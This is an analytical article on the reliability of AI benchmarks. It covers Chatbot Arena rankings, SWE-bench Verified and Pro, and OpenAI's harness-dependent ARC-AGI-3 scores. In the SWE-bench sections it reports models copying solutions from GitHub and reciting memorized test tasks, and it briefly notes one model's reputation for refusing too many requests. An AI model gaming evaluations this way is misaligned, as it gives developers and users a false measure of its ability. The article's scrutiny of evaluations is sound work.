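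- *The identical models.* Their confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Singh and colleagues' argument doesn't require anything more, because a provider that can pick the higher score benefits from noise.
- *The share of open models.* Arena put it at 40.9%, and objected to a figure of 8.8% that left out open-weight models such as Llama. The difference is mostly one of definition. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding the open-weight models gives 38.6%.
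- *The gain from training.* ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's. That correlation comes from models in general, and it might not hold for one that a developer has trained on similar prompts.

The main disagreement is about what a provider gains by picking the variant that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues think it fits models to one website's visitors. The Maverick episode supports their concern, since the version Meta tuned for voters ranked far above the one it released to the public.

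### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings.

Removing just two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. Both votes had counted heavily against the second-place version because they were losses to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

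The researchers searched for the two most damaging votes, and losing two at random would almost never have this effect. Their result shows that the top two models were practically tied. Close races in sport can be similarly sensitive. In a set of American basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters, was much less sensitive, and its leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed. It also compares only six models, so the gaps between them can be wider. Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top rankings.

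Ratings from different periods are also hard to compare, because the visitors' prompts change. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model keeps a rating based on the older mix. When the researchers simulated four models facing a changing mix of tasks, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

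### What wins votes

In 2024 many users were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked near the top while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than expected. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, examines individual comparisons and reports that the small model tended to use lists and line breaks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many requests.

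LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured the effect of style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γz))

Here z is the difference between the lengths of the two answers divided by the sum of those lengths, then rescaled so that different style features can be compared. The coefficient γ is the effect of length on votes. Before rescaling, z is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. γ is estimated together with the ratings, so votes that the formula attributes to length no longer raise a model's rating.

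Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, an answer that much longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. The correction moved several models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
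| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The correction can also go too far. A worked explanation may make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the formula could then credit length for some votes the model earned by being right. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomized trials to separate the two effects. The correction also accounts only for features that someone has thought to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone.

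The votes are informative about quality, and Chiang and colleagues found that they agreed well with experts' judgements. But the prompts in their data averaged 95 tokens and the conversations 1.3 turns, and Singh and colleagues report that the site did not accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters. A lead is therefore good evidence that visitors prefer a model's answers in short conversations, but much weaker evidence of how well it handles long documents, work that takes hours, or problems whose answers visitors can't check.

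### Rules and standing in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules as they stood in late October 2026:

- The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, with an exception for models that the provider publicly commits to releasing within two weeks.
- A provider using that exception must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.
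- Providers can still test several private variants, as capacity allows, and can withdraw them.
- If a provider tested a model privately before release, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive.
- Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired.

The first two rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard. Arena has not adopted two of Singh and colleagues' main recommendations: a ban on withdrawing scores and a fixed limit on private variants (they suggested three at a time). The April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let providers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Arena has since removed the sentence allowing this. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with them.

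On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes in its text ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. With that lead, Carbon would be expected to get 51% of the votes between the two, counting ties as half. Even against the tenth-place model, which had 1,501 points, its expected share is only 54%. The fifth-place model was 20 points behind Carbon, the same amount that picking the top scorer among 27 equally good variants would add to a score. Beside each rank, Arena now shows the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow.

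Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, one more than either Claude Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2, both of which Anthropic released later. Models differed far more in cost than in rating. Arena recommended Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, describing it as almost as good as the leaders at a tenth of the price.

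## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test that stopped separating models

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source software. A system solves a task if its code passes automated tests, so the result doesn't depend on voters' preferences. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it as standard when announcing new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to stop too, because many of the tests were faulty and some of the answers had been in models' training data.

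### How a task works

The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue, and a programmer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers then merge the change into the software or refuse it. The researchers who built the original SWE-bench in 2023 collected merged pull requests from 12 Python projects, keeping those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe what happens next:

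1. The system receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix.
2. It edits the code and submits its changes, called a patch.
3. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the system hasn't seen. Tests in one group fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the problem. Tests in the other pass both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means that the patch broke something else.
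4. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular change, so they had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution. Some issues were also too vague for anyone to know what the tests would require. According to *RealSWE* (2026), OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python developers to examine a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI kept 500, discarding 71% of the sample. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the remaining tasks in under an hour. Nearly half of these tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

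### From 2% to 80%

In 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench, the best result that the benchmark's creators reported. That test used the unfiltered set and gave the model no tools for exploring the code, so the score isn't directly comparable with later ones. On the Verified set, Brand and Denain give scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 70.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with the better of two harnesses. By February 2026 the best reported score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

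The leading systems were also too close to rank. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the top two systems each solved 396 of the 500 tasks and six more came within 14 tasks of them. The paper compares 29 pairs of leading systems, and in no pair was the difference large enough to show which was better. The benchmark was saturated even though the top two systems each failed about a fifth of its tasks.

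### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the tasks that remained difficult. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

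- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. One issue asked a tool called pyreverse to read Python's type hints, but the tests also required a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three problems, and the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

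The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. It chose them because a strong model, o3, often failed them, and faulty tests can cause failures, so this group was bound to have a higher fault rate than the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 may also have faults, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests can be passed. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark, after checking 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and finding 14 of the 40 invalid.

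If no system could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Such faults lower every system's score and leave less room for differences at the top. They don't necessarily change the systems' ranking, as long as no system has another way to find out what the tests require.

### Contamination

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes.

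OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original human fix, and had it question the other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. One AI judge rated how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited much of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number.

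These examples show that each model had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't use the audit to correct any model's score. The audit also tested versions without extended reasoning, which may differ from the versions companies enter in rankings.

Contamination can reverse a ranking when some tests require details that the task description omits. Suppose that 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge. Model A solves 376 of the other 418 tasks, or 90%, and has memorized enough to pass 31 of the 82. Model B solves 397 of the 418, or 95%, and has memorized nothing. Model A scores higher overall, with 407 tasks to Model B's 397, even though Model B solves more of the tasks that are possible without inside knowledge.

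| | Fair tasks solved | Faulty tasks passed from memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 376 | 31 | 81.4% |
| Model B | 397 | 0 | 79.4% |

Model B is better at the fair tasks, but Model A leads by two points overall. If neither model had seen the tasks in training, B would lead by 79.4% to 75.2%. The 31 memorized tasks add 6.2 points to A's score, slightly more than the best reported score rose in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

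### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. According to the paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI took these tasks from projects whose licences require anyone who reuses the code to share it on the same terms, in order to discourage developers from training on them. The best models solved about 23% at launch, and eight months later the top score was 80.3%.

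In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two groups then examined the flagged tasks separately. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary is that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this is an estimate for the whole public set, though neither group examined the tasks the filter had not flagged.

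Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests missed parts of the requested feature. The agents put these at 4.1% of the benchmark, which leaves 23.3% where the tests or the description made it hard for a correct solution to pass. A system that failed all of those could score at most 76.7%. The top-scoring system, at 80.3%, must therefore have passed at least about 26 tasks that should have been very hard to pass fairly. It could have done so by guessing well, remembering the solution or looking it up.

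Models often looked up solutions when evaluators left the internet open. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model solved 351 tasks by copying solutions word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Losing the other 114 would lower its score by 15.6 points. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark over similar copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

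Dan and several of his colleagues work at Scale AI, and their revised benchmark, published in October 2026, is the closest thing to a reply from the company. They cite OpenAI's estimate and go further, repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which together make up 66% of the original set. But 223 of the repairs changed only the files that run the grading, so the 66% can't be read as the share of tasks that were broken in OpenAI's sense. When they rewrote a task's instructions, they confirmed that the tests were fair by having an engineer who had not seen the original solve the task from the new text alone.

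The repaired benchmark is also close to saturation. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2%, but on a subset of 51 hard tasks Sonnet 5 led by 88.2% to 58.8%. The repair process may also have favoured some models. Scale's team found some of the faulty tasks by running Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 and examining their failures. Nobody checked whether the other models had also failed tasks unfairly. Opus 5 finished first, but no GPT-5.6 model placed higher than sixth.

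### Tests that accept work a maintainer would refuse

A patch can pass every test and still be unfit for use. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), covers five models and 95 tasks.

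Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had once merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than with the automated tests, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem.

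Lenient tests affect a ranking when some models benefit more than others. METR estimated each model's time horizon, here the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time:

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
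| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Sonnet 4.5 stays first. The lower places are uncertain, because most of the tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate to get some of these figures. The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults, and it does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. (It chose mostly Anthropic's models because they had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to retire the benchmark, although its audit exposed contamination in its own model too.)

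Stricter automated tests have a similar effect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a method that writes tests for parts of the code that the original tests missed, then creates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests to reject them. The method strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 Verified tasks. The scores of the top 30 systems fell by an average of 14.6 points, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that all 30 changed rank. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the changes in rank are noise, because many of these systems were already too close to rank.

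Making tests stricter can also introduce the opposite fault, rejecting correct fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the original fix, and they corrected or removed those tests before reporting their results. Both kinds of fault matter more when researchers use SWE-bench as a target for systems that rewrite their own code, because those systems can adapt to the faults.

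### The harness

A model's score also depends on its harness, which Epoch AI calls a scaffold. Epoch found that changing only the harness made "up to an 11% difference" for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Epoch does not specify in its text whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

The 15% difference is almost certainly in percentage points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports it in points and describes Epoch's chart as running from about 55% to 72%. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the model a score of 71.3%. A drop of 15 points from that score would give about 56%, close to the bottom of the chart, while a relative drop of 15% would give about 61%.

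The effect is larger than the gaps companies advertise. A chart from Moonshot that Willison reproduced shows Kimi K2 Thinking at 71.3%, GPT-5 at 74.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%, a spread of less than six points. Brand and Denain report an even bigger difference for DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report, which used a different harness.

Using one harness for every model removes this difference but can put some models at a disadvantage, since developers train their models to work with particular tools. Brand and Denain saw models fail tasks because they could not use the tools that Epoch AI supplied. In February 2026, Epoch announced a major upgrade to the harness on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and reported that scores had improved significantly.

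### When rankings survive

A benchmark can give misleading scores and still rank models correctly. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether all that use had made the scores meaningless. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could to build a test set of 10,000 new photographs in the same 1,000 categories, then ran a wide range of existing models on it.

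Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A model that scored one point higher on the old photographs scored, on average, slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test, the most recent models should have lost most of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

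Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has a new book on benchmarks, argues from results like these that rankings can be reliable even when scores are not. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Reliable rankings would help explain how flawed tests guided real progress.

The argument is weaker for language models. Nearly all the ImageNet models had learned from the same 1.2 million training photographs, so none had a head start on the test. Language model developers choose their own training data, so one model may have had far more practice than another on tasks like those in the test, or may have seen the test tasks themselves. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, found that practice on similar tasks can explain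 why one family of models appears better than another, even when no test questions have leaked.

The SWE-bench results suggest that large differences between models are more reliable than small ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether tests or maintainers judged their patches, but the order of the three models ranked between them changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing it, so that none has an advantage from earlier practice. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models but seldom with closed ones, for which a private test set is more practical.

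## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs it and keeps most of the games private so that developers can't train on them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same private games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI put the higher score in its announcement, next to other models' scores from the harness that gave Astra 62.7%.

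### The games and the human baseline

A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, takes an action such as pressing one of five keys or selecting a cell, and sees what changes. Players have to work out the rules and the goal. Nothing moves between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

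Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 55 are for a competition. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the other 55, the Semi-Private set. It is called semi-private because the companies' servers receive the games during a test, which creates a small risk of leaks.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system finishes it in a actions, its score for that level is

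(h / a)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that finishes only the first three levels, as efficiently as the baseline, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%, so a higher score doesn't always mean a system solved more levels. Systems can also earn a little extra for beating the baseline on a level, but no game can score more than 100%.

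To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game at a testing centre in San Francisco, with no instructions. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a released dataset of 458 participants.

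ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people in ten solved each one. This doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline. Among the leading AI models the paper lists at the benchmark's release, the best score was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

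### OpenAI's two settings

By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the Semi-Private games, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's difficulty to the official harness.

Sol writes private reasoning before each reply. The harness kept the replies and the record of moves but deleted the reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again at every turn without the plans behind its earlier moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part of it.

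OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it used compaction, which summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

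Both runs used the same model and games, so the experiment is good evidence that the harness had a large effect. It is weaker evidence about the effect of either setting alone, since the 38.3% comes from using both together. OpenAI also ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study in advance.

The result does not show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5, despite The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the Semi-Private games and the official harness. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier, but its testing policy describes them as harder. With the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the Semi-Private games.

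### Astra's scores and costs

In September ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, this harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. OpenAI had turned on the same two features for Sol.

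ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the Semi-Private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
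| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The choice of harness made more difference than the effort setting. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Adapter, 34 points more than its best score on the Standard harness.

The Adapter runs also cost less at every setting. ARC Prize compared 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, including some on public games, and found that the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. OpenAI's account of Sol suggests that this may be because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to produce it again.

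More surprisingly, Astra cost less at maximum effort than at any other setting, on both harnesses. A model that reasons more about each move may need fewer moves and so cost less overall, but ARC Prize does not test this explanation. Nor does ARC Prize explain why Astra scored twice as high with effort "none" as with "low" on the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary by chance. The small differences among the Adapter scores mean little in any case, because failing one of the 55 games completely would lower a score by 1.8 points, more than the gap between 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum.

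On the Standard harness, a model has to write good notes as well as solve puzzles. Astra developed a compact shorthand for its notes. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning changes to the lengths of mechanisms it had labelled by colour. A model that understood the game equally well but wrote vague notes would have to rediscover what it had already learned.

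With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so this measure of efficiency leaves out computation. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

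All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. If ARC Prize enforced that limit for earlier models, their scores are not strictly comparable with Astra's even on the same harness.

### A common interface or the company's own

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes models comparable because it gives every model the same prompt and the same information about the game, with no added tools. Otherwise, a high score might reflect the work of the people who built the harness. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

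The foundation's early tests support its concern about specialized harnesses. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The harness supplied a strategy that worked for only some games.

This evidence has little bearing on the Provider Adapter, which supplies no strategy for the games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet drew a similar distinction in a July reply to OpenAI, objecting to harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

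OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models as people use them. It trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex run them that way, so an evaluator who deletes the reasoning measures a system that few users will encounter. A shared interface can also suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder reports that it is unresolved whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, that difference may explain some of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July.

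The two harnesses measure different things, as ARC Prize now says. A software company that will run Astra with its memory features on should care more about the Adapter score. A researcher who wants to know whether Astra can do more than Sol when both receive the same limited help should use the Standard scores. Neither harness isolates the model completely, since the Standard score depends partly on note-taking and the Adapter score partly on OpenAI's software. Harnesses had also changed coding models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, though by much less.

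Comparisons with people are harder to settle. Human testers remember their earlier thoughts between moves, so the Adapter is the closer match in that respect. But ARC Prize also ran Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

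Neither the Standard harness nor the Adapter shows how much a developer trained its model on similar games. ARC Prize believes that such training, deliberate or not, affected its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Keeping the games private stops a model from memorizing the solutions, but a developer can still generate thousands of games in the same style.

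The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a partial check on Opus 5 using Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. The same check on Astra would help show how far its ability extends beyond ARC-AGI-3.

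### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 in one row. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, and the other two from the Standard harness.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake in comparing these figures and admits that the outlet had made it in its own launch coverage. The fair comparison between Astra and Sol uses the Standard harness for both:

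| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not in ARC Prize's report on Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points when both use the Standard harness. Comparing Astra's Adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8% widens the lead to 92.1 points, but the extra 37.2 points come from Astra's better harness. OpenAI's July experiment suggests that Sol would also have gained from the Adapter, but the public-set score of 38.3% can't stand in for Sol's missing Adapter score. Using Astra's Standard score also reduces its lead over Opus 5, from 69.7 points to 32.5, though Astra is still well ahead of both models.

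OpenAI also chose the highest score from any effort setting. TNW reports that the draft announcement sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's score at maximum effort on the Adapter. The choice added only 1.3 points here, but it could matter much more on the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

The scores also became part of a wider argument about AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached it. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim Astra was AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how well a model can do open-ended work.

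### A near-perfect score for Opus 5

Other developers soon reported near-perfect scores with their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's open-source harness, and compares it with the model's official 30.16%. The two scores almost certainly come from different games as well as different harnesses. The post refers to 25 games, which is the size of the public set. *Schema* (2026), a paper that tests another approach to the benchmark, notes that ARC Prize does not release the other games for general academic use.

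ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public games and that the foundation usually doesn't verify them. A perfect score on those games doesn't require reasoning. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

The system Strands describes is more capable than a replay program. Opus 5 could search a record of the game, write and run scripts, check the results and change its plan. It wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. By comparison, The Decoder reported in July that models had solved six of the public games in ARC Prize's official tests. The tools probably helped Opus 5 a great deal, but the difference between 30.16% and 99.95% doesn't measure how much.

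### Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI made another uneven comparison in November 2026, on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it with more than 300 experts, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

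IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra ran at its xhigh effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced Fable.

The nine extra tasks alone probably can't explain Astra's lead. OpenAI earlier reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark and claims a 5.2-point improvement for GPT-6.2 Astra. If both figures use the same scoring, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59%. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on all nine extra tasks, it would have averaged 61.7% on the other 113 and led by 2.7 points.

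Chance is harder to rule out. With so few tasks, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 6.4 points if the two scores were independent, more than the lead itself. Comparing the models task by task on the 113 they share would give a more precise answer.

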